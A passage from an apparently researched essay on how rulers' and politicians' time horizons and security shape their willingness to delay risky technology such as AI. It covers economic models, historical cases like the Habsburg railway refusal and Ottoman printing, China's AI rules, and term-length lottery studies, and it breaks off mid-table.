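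His second model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk when AI is adopted. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average. The table gives the largest chance of extinction the planner would accept for each of three possible rewards.

| γ | 10% yearly growth | Infinite consumption | 10% yearly growth and average lifespan of 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
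| 1.01 (almost log utility) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

If wellbeing has a ceiling, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk. Longer life justifies a much larger one, because extra years of life don't lose their value as extra consumption does. By this reasoning, a ruler who already has nearly everything money can buy should accept less risk for greater wealth than his poorest subjects would, though he might accept a great deal of risk for a cure for ageing. If he cared only about his own life, expected to live five more years and thought AI would extend that to ten, he would accept any risk below 50%.

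Greater patience can raise or lower the acceptable risk. When infinite consumption is the only reward and γ is 2, Jones finds that discounting the future less lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%, since a longer future is at stake. If AI also doubles lifespans, the same change raises it from about 30% to 91%, because the planner gives great weight to the longer lives of everyone who will live later. A very patient person who believed AI would soon defeat ageing could therefore accept a greater risk than someone less patient.

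These figures compare using AI now with never using it. Jones acknowledges that waiting may be best if safety research might lower the risk. A planner who would accept a 29% risk if the only alternative were never using AI might still prefer a four-year delay that cut the risk from 10% to 2%. A forum post, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, adds the option of a pause to Jones's model. Its author announced in August 2025 that the original code contained an error, and that a pause is worthwhile in some cases in the corrected version.

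### Alternation in power and present bias

The worked model treats each ruler's decision separately, but a pause lasts only if his successors continue it. Economists have studied this problem mainly through public debt. In *A Positive Theory of Fiscal Deficits and Government Debt* (Alesina and Tabellini, 1990), policymakers who want different public goods alternate in office, and each uses debt to influence the next one's choices. They borrow more than a social planner would, and they borrow most when they disagree sharply and expect to lose office.

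Aguiar and Amador (2011), in *Growth in the Shadow of Expropriation*, use a similar idea to study growth. They credit Amador's earlier work with finding that turnover makes governments behave as if they had present bias. A person with present bias gives extra weight to today over tomorrow but treats two distant days almost alike, so he plans to start saving next month, then puts it off again when next month comes.

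To see how an election produces this, suppose two parties each have an even chance of winning each year's election, whoever is in office. A party values a unit of national spending at 2 when it governs, because it chooses what the money buys, and at 1 when it doesn't. The governing party therefore values a unit spent this year at 2 and a unit spent in any later year at 1.5, the average of 2 and 1, even if it isn't impatient at all.

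Suppose a precaution costs 10 in one year and saves 12 in the next. If the party pays now, the cost counts as 20 and the benefit as 18, so it refuses. If it plans to pay next year, the cost counts as 15 and the benefit still counts as 18, so it approves. But next year's government, whichever party forms it, will do the first calculation and postpone the precaution again. In the same way, two parties could both sincerely support a pause on dangerous AI starting after the next election, but keep postponing it indefinitely.

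In Aguiar and Amador's model, a longer stay in power doesn't always make a ruler more patient. A ruler might have a 90% chance of surviving each year but no chance of returning once he falls. If he and one of these parties both value spending at 2 in office and 1 out of it, he gives next year 95% of the weight he gives this year, and the party gives it 75%. Ten years ahead, the ruler's weight has dropped to 67%, while the party's is still 75% because it has an even chance of being back in government. The party is the more patient from the seventh year on. Aguiar and Amador make the general point that a long spell in power may still be a ruler's last, which gives him a reason to act while he can. That reason disappears only if he is certain never to lose office, or if he values spending equally in and out of it.

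In one growth model, a government's short-term impatience delays investment but need not reduce it in the long run, since every government puts reasonable weight on the distant future. Delaying precautions against a catastrophe is more dangerous than delaying investment, because the catastrophe may happen before the precautions are in place.

In *A Theory of Government Procrastination*, Furusawa and Lai (2013) apply present bias to a single project with an upfront cost and lasting benefits. One of their examples is the flood defences of New Orleans, which the government left weak for years despite the known danger from hurricanes. Suppose a project gives society a benefit of 1 a year from the year it is built, and everyone has a discount factor of 0.9, so the benefits are worth 10 in total. Two parties have even chances in every election, and neither gets anything from the project while in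 opposition. Their formulas then imply that whoever is in office builds it at once if it costs less than about 1.8, and that nobody ever builds it if it costs more than 5.5. At costs in between, each party would build it if the other never would, but would prefer its opponent to pay for it, so society may wait years for a project worth several times its cost.

A dominant party delays less when the cost is high. If one party has a 90% chance of winning each election, it will pay up to 9.1, because it expects to be in office for most of the benefits. The weaker party becomes less willing to act during its rare turns in government, and leaves any project costing more than about 1.1 to its stronger rival. Dominance can therefore delay cheap projects while speeding up expensive ones. Furusawa and Lai suggest that this helps explain how China built thousands of kilometres of high-speed railway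 in a few years. A railway also gives the government a visible result of its spending, unlike a precaution against a disaster that may never happen. The electoral advantage in their model belongs to a party, which could stay in power for decades while replacing its leader every few years.

Turnover also gives the insecure ruler less reason to delay deployment to protect his own life. Suppose he has a 30% chance of losing office each year, the risk from deployment falls by two percentage points a year, and any successor who takes over before the four years are up will deploy immediately. Waiting then lowers the expected risk from 10% to about 5%, instead of 2%. He would choose to wait only if he valued the lives at stake at more than about 16 years in office, rather than 10.

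A government that puts off a precaution because of present bias, rather than indifference to the future, still wants its successors to take it. It may therefore spend money now to influence them. In *Technology and Time Inconsistency*, Harstad (2020) argues that politicians who fear losing power may invest in green technologies that encourage later politicians to act sustainably. He finds the case for subsidies strongest for technologies that take a long time to mature or that make later green investments more worthwhile. With AI, a government unwilling to slow development itself might still fund better methods of testing dangerous systems, which would make it easier for the next government to be careful.

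Treaties can serve the same purpose. *Present Bias in Politics and Self-Committing Treaties* (Harstad and Kessler, 2024) models governments that want future environmental policy to be sustainable but are tempted to raise consumption while in office. This conflict leads more countries to sign, especially where politics is unstable and polarised. In the model, a leader who expects to lose office soon may therefore be more willing to join a treaty, because it will bind his successors.

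## Historical cases of rulers who blocked new technology

Some rulers have tried to keep useful technologies out of their countries. In the last section's models, by contrast, a ruler wants a powerful technology and only has to decide when to deploy it. In Robinson's account, dictators let roads decay because roads helped their opponents organise. Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) extended that idea to new technology in general in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*. They use the term "political replacement effect" for a ruler's fear that a new technology will make him more likely to lose power.

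In their account, these rulers fear losing power more than losing money. A group that kept control of the government could tax whoever profited from a new technology, so it would have little reason to block the technology. British landowners, for example, supported industrialisation because they stayed in power, even though it lowered the value of their land.

A new technology can weaken a ruler by enriching a rival group, such as factory owners, who then use their money to compete with him. It can also make unrest harder to predict. Suppose a ruler has 1,000 soldiers and knows that only two of his ten provinces are restless, so he sends 500 to each. If railways and factories might cause unrest in any of the ten, he can station only 100 in each.

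### Why rulers in the middle block

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a ruler decides whether to allow a technology that costs nothing and raises output by a fraction *g*. Citizens then decide whether to replace him. The cost of replacing him varies with circumstances, but on average it is higher when he has a larger advantage, *a*, over his rivals. If he blocks the technology, life goes on as before and his advantage is *k* times as large. But citizens then have a reason to remove him, since any new ruler would adopt the technology at once. His chance of staying in power is ½ + *a* if he allows the technology and ½ + *ka* − *g* if he blocks it, and neither can go below 0 or above 1. Allowing it also gives him more output to tax, so he allows it if

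(1 + *g*) × (chance of survival if he allows it) ≥ chance of survival if he blocks it.

The table uses made-up values: the technology adds 10% to output, and blocking it triples the ruler's advantage.

| Ruler's advantage, *a* | Chance of survival if he allows it | Chance of survival if he blocks it | His choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | allows |
| 0.1 | 60% | 70% | blocks |
| 0.2 | 70% | 100% | blocks |
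| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | allows |

A ruler with no advantage allows the technology because citizens are more likely to throw him out if he blocks it. A ruler with a very large advantage allows it because nobody can remove him either way and he wants the extra revenue. A ruler in between (from about 0.08 to 0.41 in this example) blocks it because the security he would lose matters more to him than the revenue he would gain. Making a weak ruler more secure can therefore lead him to block the technology, and he will allow it again only if he becomes much more secure still.

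The discount factor doesn't appear in this condition. A patient ruler and an impatient one with the same advantage make the same choice, because the technology raises the value of all their later years in power by the same proportion. Patience does matter when office also brings a fixed income, such as rent from estates worked by serfs. This income makes a ruler more likely to block, because he has more to lose and new technology would not increase it. Acemoglu and Robinson's formula implies that a patient ruler is then slightly less likely to block than an impatient one, since his tax revenue would keep growing while the rents stayed the same. In Robinson's basic model of roads, greater patience always makes the elite invest less, so the direction of patience's effect depends on the model.

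A foreign threat makes blocking less attractive, because a poorer country is easier to invade and an invasion would end the ruler's reign. Suppose the ruler with an advantage of 0.1 has an 80% chance of escaping invasion if he blocks the technology and an 88% chance if he allows it. Blocking gives him a 56% chance of surviving both dangers. Allowing it gives him a 53% chance, but he would have 10% more to tax, which makes that option worth as much to him as a 58% chance of survival without the extra revenue. He therefore switches to allowing the technology. The ruler with an advantage of 0.2 would still block it.

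### Railways and factories

Francis I, who ruled the Habsburg Empire until 1835, refused to approve a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country." His officials had feared since the 1790s that factories would create a working class that spread revolutionary ideas. The empire got its first steam railway only after he died, and its government did little to promote industry until after the revolution of 1848.

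Nicholas I of Russia, who reigned from 1825 to 1855, had similar fears. Historians cited by Acemoglu and Robinson say that his government expected factories to gather potential revolutionaries in cities and railways to help them travel. Russia opened a short railway line to Tsarskoye Selo in 1837 and a line between St Petersburg and Moscow in 1851, though Acemoglu and Robinson count only one line in his reign. Nicholas therefore slowed the spread of railways more than he prevented it. After Russia lost the Crimean War, his son Alexander II began building railways on a large scale. The government's fears proved reasonable, as industrialisation brought unrest to the cities and then the revolution of 1905.

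Both empires fell far behind Britain. On an index of industrialisation per person that sets Britain in 1900 at 100, Britain rose from 16 to 64 between 1800 and 1860, while Austria-Hungary rose from 7 to 11 and Russia from 6 to 8.

Acemoglu and Robinson think British landowners felt secure enough to let industry grow. The House of Lords protected their interests, and they gave up power slowly through voting reforms in 1832, 1867 and 1884. Many had also invested in trade, so they had less to lose. In Prussia, landowners at first opposed factories in the east because they feared socialism. From the 1850s they allied with industrialists, and the constitution of the new German Empire let Prussia's conservatives block national laws they disliked. Germany's industrialization index rose from 15 in 1860 to 85 in 1913.

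Japan's Tokugawa rulers almost completely prohibited overseas trade. After an American fleet arrived in Tokyo Bay in 1853, Japan's leaders began industrialising to resist the Western powers. The government that took over in 1868 kept firm control of industrialisation, removing the powers of the great lords and leaving much of industry to a few wealthy families close to the state.

### How much these cases prove

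Acemoglu and Robinson call their interpretations "necessarily speculative" and say their main contribution is direct evidence that the mechanism was important in the nineteenth century. Francis's remark is good evidence of this because it gives his reason for refusing the railway. But Acemoglu and Robinson chose countries whose histories they already knew, so the cases can't show how often rulers block technology.

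They also have no separate measure of how secure each elite was. British landowners count as secure although they lost most of their power over the following century, while a tsar who personally appointed every minister counts as insecure. Without such a measure, it would be easy to infer a ruler's insecurity from his blocking of railways and then use that insecurity to explain the blocking.

It is also unclear why these rulers stopped blocking new technology. Defeat in Crimea showed Russia's rulers that foreign armies could beat them, but Acemoglu and Robinson think it probably weakened the monarchy at home too. In their model, either a greater foreign threat or a weaker monarchy could have ended the blocking. They also mention Austria-Hungary when they introduce the effect of outside threats, although the shock there was a revolution.

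By most measures, Francis and Nicholas had long time horizons. Francis reigned for more than forty years and Nicholas for thirty, and a son succeeded each of them. Both emperors held industry back, while British governments that changed every few years let it go ahead. Long reigns did bring delay in these two empires, but the rulers' aim was to protect the monarchy from revolution.

### Printing in the Ottoman Empire

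The Ottoman restriction of printing lasted much longer, and historians disagree more about its causes. By 1480, three decades after the invention of the press, more than 110 presses were working in western Europe. The Ottoman government did not authorize one in Istanbul until the 1720s for printing Turkish, which then used Arabic letters.

Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin (2012) argue in *The political economy of mass printing* that the Ottoman sultans delayed printing to protect their legitimacy, which made people more willing to pay taxes. Much of that legitimacy came from religious scholars, who gave the Friday sermon in the sultan's name and encouraged people to believe he had a right to rule. The scholars' authority depended on teaching in person, and cheap books would have weakened it by letting people learn without them.

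Suppose a country produces 100 and the sultan collects 20% of it. If printing raised output to 110 but weakened the scholars enough to cut his share to 17%, his revenue would fall from 20 to 18.7, and he would be better off banning it. If only some uses of the press did this damage, he would be better off forbidding those and allowing the rest. The sultans let Jewish printers open a press in Istanbul in 1493, and Armenians in the 1560s, provided they didn't use Arabic letters. In Europe, universities had already broken the Church's hold on book production, so kings had less to lose from the press.

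By the eighteenth century, corruption had damaged the scholars' reputation and a few families held many of the top posts. Local notables had become a more important source of support for the sultan. Ahmed III then allowed İbrahim Müteferrika and his partner to print, though not on religious subjects.

Many histories say that Bayezid II banned printing in 1485 and that his son renewed the ban in 1515, on pain of death. *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (Schwartz 2017) traces this story to a rumour that began in early modern Europe and that Ottomans adopted in the nineteenth century. Coşgel and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has produced the decree, but they still infer a severe restriction from the promise in Müteferrika's permit that printing would not "again be hidden." They add that all the printed books in Arabic script found in the empire from before the eighteenth century came from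 abroad. But a shortage of buyers could also explain why nobody printed them locally.

Demand for printed books was probably low. Ottoman wages were well below those in north-western Europe, and historians usually put Ottoman literacy at 2–3% even around 1800, compared with 10–30% in western Europe in the sixteenth century. Müteferrika printed only 17 books, and later presses produced 16 more by the end of the century. Ayalon's *The Arabic Print Revolution* presents Müteferrika's press as an accident in a setting that was not ready for it. Coşgel and colleagues argue, however, that the Quran and other religious texts would have sold well despite low literacy, as bibles did in Europe. The small output after the 1720s can't settle this, because the permit excluded those texts.

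Pressure from scribes may also have delayed Ottoman printing. Titleman's *Mobility, Change, and A Shared History* lists it among the usual explanations, along with the difficulty of printing Arabic. In Paris the scribes' guild held up printing for about twenty years. If scribes were the main obstacle in Istanbul too, the delay is weak evidence of how secure the sultans felt. But Başaran's *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition* (2023) disputes the idea that scholars and calligraphers opposed printing. Scholars checked Müteferrika's books for errors, and senior judges revived his press after he died. This evidence dates from after the sultan had approved printing, so it doesn't show what scholars thought in 1490.

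### Danger to the ruler and danger to the public

The Ottoman sultans adopted guns much faster than the printing press. Their infantry began using firearms within a few decades of first encountering them in the 1380s, and most of these soldiers carried them by the mid-sixteenth century. Guns are physically more dangerous than books, but they helped the sultans conquer territory and collect taxes. Prussia's government was similarly suspicious of railways at first, while it supported industries with military uses. If the political explanations are right, these rulers screened new technologies for danger to themselves.

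When a long-ruling government holds back a technology, the delay alone is not evidence that it is patient about catastrophe, because it may only be protecting its power. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, new technology always benefits the public, so blocking it always hurts them. If the technology were dangerous, a ruler who blocked it to keep his throne might save his subjects by accident. But he would readily accept a more dangerous technology that kept him in power, and he might stop blocking when a foreign rival alarmed him, whether or not the technology had become safer.

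### Facial recognition in China

Some kinds of AI make rulers more secure, whereas Francis expected railways to make him less so. Facial recognition helps police identify and track suspects. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested in *AI-tocracy* whether Chinese authorities buy it to control unrest and whether those purchases encourage innovation. According to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*, they combined records of 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and data on AI firms' new software and exports.

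Police in places that had just had unrest bought more facial recognition technology in the next quarter. Something else might have caused both, so Beraja and colleagues also looked at changes in unrest caused by local weather, and found similar results. Police in places with recent unrest also bought more high-resolution cameras.

One test of whether the technology worked used weather that usually brings people out to protest. Such weather led to less unrest where police had already built up more facial recognition. AI bought by other government departments made no such difference, which suggests that police use was responsible, rather than a general difference between richer and poorer places. But the records of unrest come from news reports. If police with more AI also became better at keeping protests out of the news, the results would overstate how much unrest fell.

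Beraja and colleagues then followed firms that won their first police contract in a place with above-median unrest in the previous quarter. Two years later these firms were producing about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6%, with gains in both commercial and government software. They also became three times as likely to start exporting. Contracts with other government departments in the same places had a smaller effect on commercial software, so having an official customer doesn't fully explain the gains. Firms without contracts showed no detectable harm.

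"AI-tocracy" doesn't claim that AI is the main source of China's political stability or that repression is the main source of its AI industry. It counts new products, which it says are generally small inventions, not major advances. Still, its results describe a technology that makes a ruler safer and increases output. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, no ruler would block such a technology, however secure or insecure he was.

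### China's rules for chatbots

A chatbot that answers questions for millions of people is more like a printing press. China allows such systems but controls what they produce. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert state power. Services that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. Other provisions serve users as well as the Communist Party by forbidding discrimination and protecting personal data.

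The first draft, from April 2023, was stricter. It would have required providers to guarantee that their training data was accurate, whereas under the final version they have to take effective steps to improve its accuracy. The final version also exempts systems that developers don't offer to the public in mainland China.

Later documents made the controls more specific. Under technical requirements published in February 2024, providers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. A model must refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. A national standard based on these requirements took effect in November 2025, two months after rules requiring providers to label AI-generated content.

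This is close to a case Coşgel and colleagues describe, in which a ruler permits the profitable uses of a technology and forbids those that threaten him. The exemption matters for catastrophic risk because the 2023 measures would not cover a company that trained a very dangerous model for its own use. China has other policies that address such dangers, but the 2023 measures are mostly about what the public might read.

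### Whether AI removes the motive to block

*Tearing at the Seams?* (Von Knebel, 2026) argues that AI could make autocrats much more secure by making repression easier and coups less likely. Von Knebel also expects automation to make governments less dependent on soldiers and educated workers, whose cooperation once gave elites a reason to share power. His argument combines a literature review with forecasts, and much of it depends on large-scale automation that has not happened yet. If he is right, more autocrats would become secure enough to allow new technology, and they would no longer have the motive Francis had for refusing railways.

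A ruler who expected AI to strengthen him in this way would also have a new reason to hurry. In the last section's worked model, a ruler with a 5% yearly chance of losing office and no impatience slightly preferred to wait four years, because that would cut the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 2%. Suppose that deployment would also cut his yearly chance of losing office to 3%. Deploying now would then be worth 45.0 years of ordinary office to him, and waiting 43.6, so he would deploy now and take the 10% risk. If he survived, his longer expected tenure would give him more reason to be careful with the next technology.

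AI may not always strengthen the ruler, though. Facial recognition helps whoever commands the police, but more capable systems might instead help a general, a company or the engineers who run them. A ruler who expected this would want to block those systems to protect his power, as earlier rulers did with other technologies. An AI that escaped human control could endanger the public and also remove him. If he believed this could happen, he might be careful about loss of control even if he cared only about himself.

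## Lotteries and survey experiments on politicians' horizons

The histories of Francis I and Nicholas I can't show what either emperor would have done with a shorter reign. Comparing countries with different term lengths doesn't solve this either, since each country may have chosen its terms to suit its politics. Even in the US Senate, where a third of the members face election every two years, the senators closest to an election won their seats in a different year from the rest, and perhaps on different promises. When a lottery assigns the terms, any gap in behaviour too large to be luck must come from the assigned terms.

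### Long and short terms in Argentina

In *Term Length and Political Performance* (2008), Dal Bó and Rossi studied two lotteries in Argentina's Congress. When democracy returned in 1983, voters elected all 254 members of the lower house at once. Deputies normally serve four years, but the constitution requires elections for half the seats every two years, so half of the first deputies had to serve two-year terms. Each party's delegation from each province divided its members as evenly as it could into two groups, and a public draw in January 1984 then decided which group would get the longer term.

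Dal Bó and Rossi compared the groups over the next two years, while both were in office. Deputies with four-year terms attended about 3% more floor sessions and 12% more committee meetings, and signed 14–19% more committee bills. About twice as many of their own bills became law, or 45% more if the count includes bills they had only endorsed. These deputies also made more speeches and introduced more bills, but those differences could be due to chance.

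Monthly records count against the idea that the draw simply discouraged the losers. Discouragement should have opened the gap at once and then faded, but the gap generally lasted well beyond the first few months. Campaigning by deputies with short terms doesn't seem to explain the gap well either. It would have widened the gap in the second year, and made it largest for deputies who had to travel to provinces far from Buenos Aires. The gap in committee work did grow in the second year, but distance didn't increase it, and the other measures gave the campaigning explanation no consistent support. Legislators told Dal Bó and Rossi that campaigning in Argentina is largely a team effort, so deputies who aren't running often campaign too.

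Dal Bó and Rossi think the most likely explanation is that deputies work harder when they expect to be in office to collect the rewards. Bills took an average of 327 days to pass, not counting drafting time. A deputy who studied the border dispute with Chile could use that knowledge for years, and one who closed his law firm or bought a flat near Congress needed enough time in office to make that worthwhile. Only 25% of these deputies won re-election, so a deputy with a two-year term had a one-in-four chance of being in office three years later, while one with a four-year term was almost certain to be.

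If this explanation is right, the draw should matter less to deputies in safe seats. A deputy with a 90% chance of re-election would probably be in office three years later whichever term he drew. Dal Bó and Rossi counted deputies as safe if they were in the top half of their party's winning candidates in their province. Among these deputies, the longer term had a smaller effect on five of the six measures. The difference was clearest for floor attendance, committee attendance and bills passed.

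A second lottery, in 2001, gave 71 senators terms of two, four or six years. Senators with four or six years introduced 49% more bills in the first two years than those with two. Their attendance and the number of their bills that passed were also slightly higher, but not by enough to rule out chance. Senators with six years introduced 81% more bills than those with four and had 64% more passed. Neither the four-year nor the six-year group had any reason to campaign yet, so this comparison is better evidence against the campaigning explanation than anything from the lower house. But the analysis included only 65 senators, so the sizes of these effects are very uncertain.

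The published version, Dal Bó and Rossi's *Term Length and the Effort of Politicians* (2011), combines the separate measures into an index and again finds that longer terms increase effort. The two lotteries are good evidence that politicians respond to how long they expect to stay. But the rewards for effort go to the politician, and a hard-working deputy may spend his time on bills that help nobody in the long run. Domingo Purita, a Peronist, introduced 123 bills, of which one passed, while Jesús Rodríguez, who later played an important part in the budget committee, introduced a single bill, which passed.

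### Term lotteries in American state senates

In Arkansas, Texas and Illinois, every state senate seat is up for election after redistricting. A lottery then determines which senators face voters again in two years and which in four. In Arkansas, senators draw from a jar of plastic eggs containing slips marked 2 or 4. *Drawing Your Senator from a Jar* (Titiunik 2016) compares how the two groups behaved in the first two years.

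| Senate | Votes missed: two-year term | Votes missed: four-year term | Bills introduced: two-year term | Bills introduced: four-year term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas, 2003 | 3.1% | 3.7% | 20.6 | 30.7 |
| Texas, 1993–95 | 4.5% | 2.4% | 50.2 | 50.7 |
| Texas, 2003 | 2.9% | 1.1% | 60.1 | 76.9 |
| Illinois, 2003 | 11.1% | 10.7% | 80.0 | 67.6 |

The gap in bills in Arkansas and both gaps in missed votes in Texas are too large to attribute to chance. The 2003 gap in bills in Texas is borderline, and Illinois shows no reliable difference in either measure. The results vary considerably by state, but wherever the difference is clear, senators with longer terms did more legislative work.

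The timing of the 1993 draw makes the Texas result more convincing, because the senate met in January but didn't draw lots until late March. Before the draw, senators who would draw two-year terms missed 2.1% of votes and those who would draw four-year terms missed 2.6%. Afterwards, they missed 4.5% and 2.7% respectively.

In all three states, senators with two-year terms were no closer to their districts politically than senators with longer terms. Titiunik ranked senators from liberal to conservative by their votes and compared each senator's rank with the district's, to test supporters' claim that short terms keep politicians close to their voters.

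Campaigning is harder to rule out as an explanation here than in Argentina, because senators with short terms in Arkansas and Illinois raised far more money in the last months before their election. In Texas, however, both groups raised similar amounts. The 2003 sessions in Texas and Arkansas also ended in May, about a year and a half before the two-year senators faced voters. Titiunik warns that giving every senator a longer term might have different effects from giving it to half of them, since legislators respond to one another.

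### Senators who could not run again

Arkansas also offers a way to test how politicians behave when they can no longer seek re-election. Ordinary comparisons between last-term officials and others can mislead, because politicians often retire when they expect to lose. Titiunik and Feher (2018), in *Legislative behaviour absent re-election incentives*, used the state's term limits, which allowed senators two four-year terms but didn't count two-year terms. A senator who drew a four-year term in 2002 could run again only in 2006, while one who drew a two-year term could run in both 2004 and 2008. In the 2007 session, therefore, only the senator who had drawn four years was a lame duck.

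Titiunik and Feher combined this group with an earlier one, whose members they observed in 1997. Of the 64 senators in the two lotteries, 49 were still in office when the sessions began, and 26 of those 49 were lame ducks. The last column of the table gives the largest loss of effort that the data can't rule out with 95% confidence, assuming lame-duck status affects every senator equally.

| Measure | Lame ducks | Senators who could run again | Largest loss of effort not ruled out |
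|---|---|---|---|
| Bills introduced | 22.9 | 21.5 | 4.4 fewer |
| Bills passed | 14.6 | 13.4 | 2.7 fewer |
| Ceremonial resolutions | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.25 fewer |
| Other senators' bills cosponsored | 36.7 | 40.9 | 12.7 fewer |
| Votes missed | 2.4% | 1.1% | 3.1 points more |

None of the five differences is statistically detectable. Without one lame duck who missed 31% of votes in 2007, the gap in missed votes falls to 0.7 points. Titiunik and Feher conclude that lame ducks did not cut their effort drastically, except possibly in cosponsoring bills, but they can't rule out moderate falls. A drop of 4.4 bills is about a fifth of what the other senators introduced. The estimated effect of a longer term on bills introduced in Argentina's lower house was 14–20%, and an effect of that size could have gone undetected in Arkansas.

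Fifteen senators had left before the sessions began, which could have distorted the comparison. Titiunik and Feher therefore assumed that the missing lame ducks would have been relatively unproductive and the other missing senators relatively productive. Even then, the estimated average loss was only 2.75 bills introduced and 1.78 passed. These estimates don't account for the uncertainty from such a small sample.

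Longer terms can increase effort even if losing the chance of re-election changes little. The Arkansas lame ducks had just started their last four-year terms, so they were sure of about four more years in office. The senators who could run again were halfway through their terms and were sure of only about two. Suppose each of these senators had a 90% chance of re-election. A reward that arrived in three years would then be worth its full value to a lame duck and 90% of it to the others. A lame duck would miss only rewards more than four years away. If most legislative work brings rewards within a year or two, as the 327-day delay in Argentina suggests, the lame ducks had plenty of time to receive them.

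The Arkansas lottery also gave the lame ducks a longer guaranteed stay in office, which might have made them work harder and offset any drop in effort from losing the chance of re-election. The senators in the study had won an average of 88% of the vote, so fear of defeat can't have been much of a motive. The job was also part-time, so few needed to spend their last term looking for another one. Titiunik and Feher caution that the results might be different in a full-time legislature with close elections.

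The Arkansas result weakens the idea that politicians stop working as soon as voters can no longer punish them. It doesn't contradict Posner's argument about tsunami sirens, because it comes from the first year of a four-year term and measures work with much quicker rewards than installing sirens.

### Measuring politicians' own patience

Surveys can measure patience more directly, by asking politicians to choose between sooner and later benefits. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017) asked members of parliament and ordinary citizens in Belgium, Canada and Israel how large the return on an investment would have to be for them to wait two years for it. A lower figure means more patience.

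*Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”* reports averages of 14.3 for 211 politicians and 14.6 for 1,538 citizens, a difference well within the margin of error. Canadian politicians seemed somewhat more patient than Canadian citizens (13.8 against 14.9), Israeli politicians seemed somewhat less patient than Israeli citizens (16.6 against 15.8), and the two groups in Belgium had the same average. Mentioning an election raised the politicians' average from 14.0 to 14.7, which could be chance. These averages give little sign that politicians as a group are more short-sighted than citizens, although Sheffer and colleagues describe the two groups' time preferences as distinct. The samples were also not perfectly representative. Conservatives held 54% of the seats in Canada's House of Commons but made up only 22% of the Canadian politicians in this round of interviews.

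Politicians differed more from citizens when deciding whether to abandon a failing project. After being told that a government loan programme had missed its target, 84% of politicians and 71% of citizens voted to put another $100 million into it. A leader who had already spent heavily on a dangerous AI project might likewise be reluctant to stop it, however long he expected to stay in office.

Sheffer, Loewen and Lucas (2023), in *Long-term policymaking and politicians' beliefs about voters*, posed a more realistic choice. Over three years, they asked more than 1,500 local politicians in Canada what to do about a crumbling bridge. Quick repairs would last ten years, while a new bridge would last at least sixty but take five years to build while disrupting traffic. Each year, a majority chose the new bridge. When they made the disruption sound worse and the quick repairs sound easier, support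 for the new bridge fell by about 12 percentage points.

Politicians close to an election were no less likely to choose the new bridge. Their beliefs about voters predicted their choices better. Those who thought voters focus on the short term were 16 points less likely to choose the bridge than those who thought voters take a long view. These beliefs may not be the cause, since politicians who favour long-term projects might assume that voters agree with them. But if the beliefs do affect the choice, persuading a politician that voters care about a distant danger could make him more patient without changing his term.

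Local politicians in Canada usually win re-election, which may be why the date of the next election made no difference. Many could expect to be in office when the new bridge opened, and its benefits were certain and easy to see. Spending money to prevent an AI disaster that may never happen is harder to defend to voters. Politicians also face no consequences for their answers in a survey.

### From legislators to heads of government

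A head of government considering whether to delay a dangerous technology may need a much longer horizon than any of these lotteries provided. In the earlier worked model, waiting cut the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 2%. A leader in that model who is certain to serve a fixed number of years, and values them equally, needs at least 3.9 years left to accept a one-year delay, nearly eight to accept a two-year delay and nearly sixteen to accept a four-year one. Lengthening his term from two years to four would therefore be just enough to make him accept a one-year delay, and six years would be too short for a two-year delay. Dal Bó and Rossi say their results don't imply that effort would keep increasing if terms were lengthened indefinitely.

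The outcomes are also very different from decisions about catastrophe. Bills and attendance measure how much legislators did, and these studies did not sort the bills by how long-term their goals were. A senator with more time might use it to write a careful safety law, or to win a data centre for his district.

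## How leaders behave in their last permitted term

Studies of governors, mayors and presidents in their last terms extend the evidence beyond legislators. Researchers usually compare lame ducks, who can't run again, with officials who can. They compare each state with itself at other times, so a state that always has a large budget doesn't distort the result, and they remove the effect of anything that affected every state in the same year, such as a recession. If Oregon still spends more under lame ducks than under its other governors, they attribute the gap to the term limit.

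A last term shortens a leader's future in office and frees him from the next election, and these two changes can affect policies with late benefits differently. A leader who only became more short-sighted would tend to neglect such policies wherever he governed. A leader who no longer needed votes would tend to follow his own views, so he might do less for the distant future if voters had pushed him towards it, or more if they had held him back.

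### Governors' budgets

Besley and Case (1995), in *Does electoral accountability affect economic policy choices?*, studied American governors from 1950 to 1986. They treated a term limit as a change in how heavily a governor discounts the future, and assumed that a hard-working governor keeps taxes and spending down. According to Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose (2006), in *Accountability, Selection, and Term Limits*, spending was $14 per person higher under lame ducks and taxes were $7 higher, in 1982 dollars. These differences are small, between 1% and 2% of the average budget. The difference in total taxes fell just short of statistical significance, but the differences in sales and income taxes were significant. Besley and Case also found that state income was lower when the limit applied.

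Term limits affected taxes and spending when a Democrat was in office. If a last term only made governors more short-sighted, Republicans should have changed taxes and spending too. Higher spending is also poor evidence of short-sightedness, since a governor might raise taxes to build flood defences. The 1993 working paper version adds that the Democratic party seemed to do worse in elections after a Democratic lame duck. A party that hopes to stay in power therefore has a reason to restrain a leader who is about to leave office.

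When Besley and Case extended their data to the mid-1990s, the effect had faded. Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose thought this was because the mix of lame ducks had changed. At the start of the period, when many states allowed governors only one term, 70% of lame ducks were in their first term, but by the end only 5% were. Second-term lame ducks have already won re-election, so they are likely to be more able than newcomers, which could hide any fall in their effort.

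Their later paper, *Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections* (2011), models this. Suppose half of all new governors are competent. Incompetent governors never produce a good result. Competent ones always do if they work hard, and 60% of the time if they don't. Half of the competent governors who can run again work hard, but nobody works hard in a last term. Voters re-elect only governors who produce a good result.

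| Governor | Chance that he is competent | Chance of a good result |
|---|---|---|
| First term, cannot run again | 50% | 30% |
| First term, can run again | 50% | 40% |
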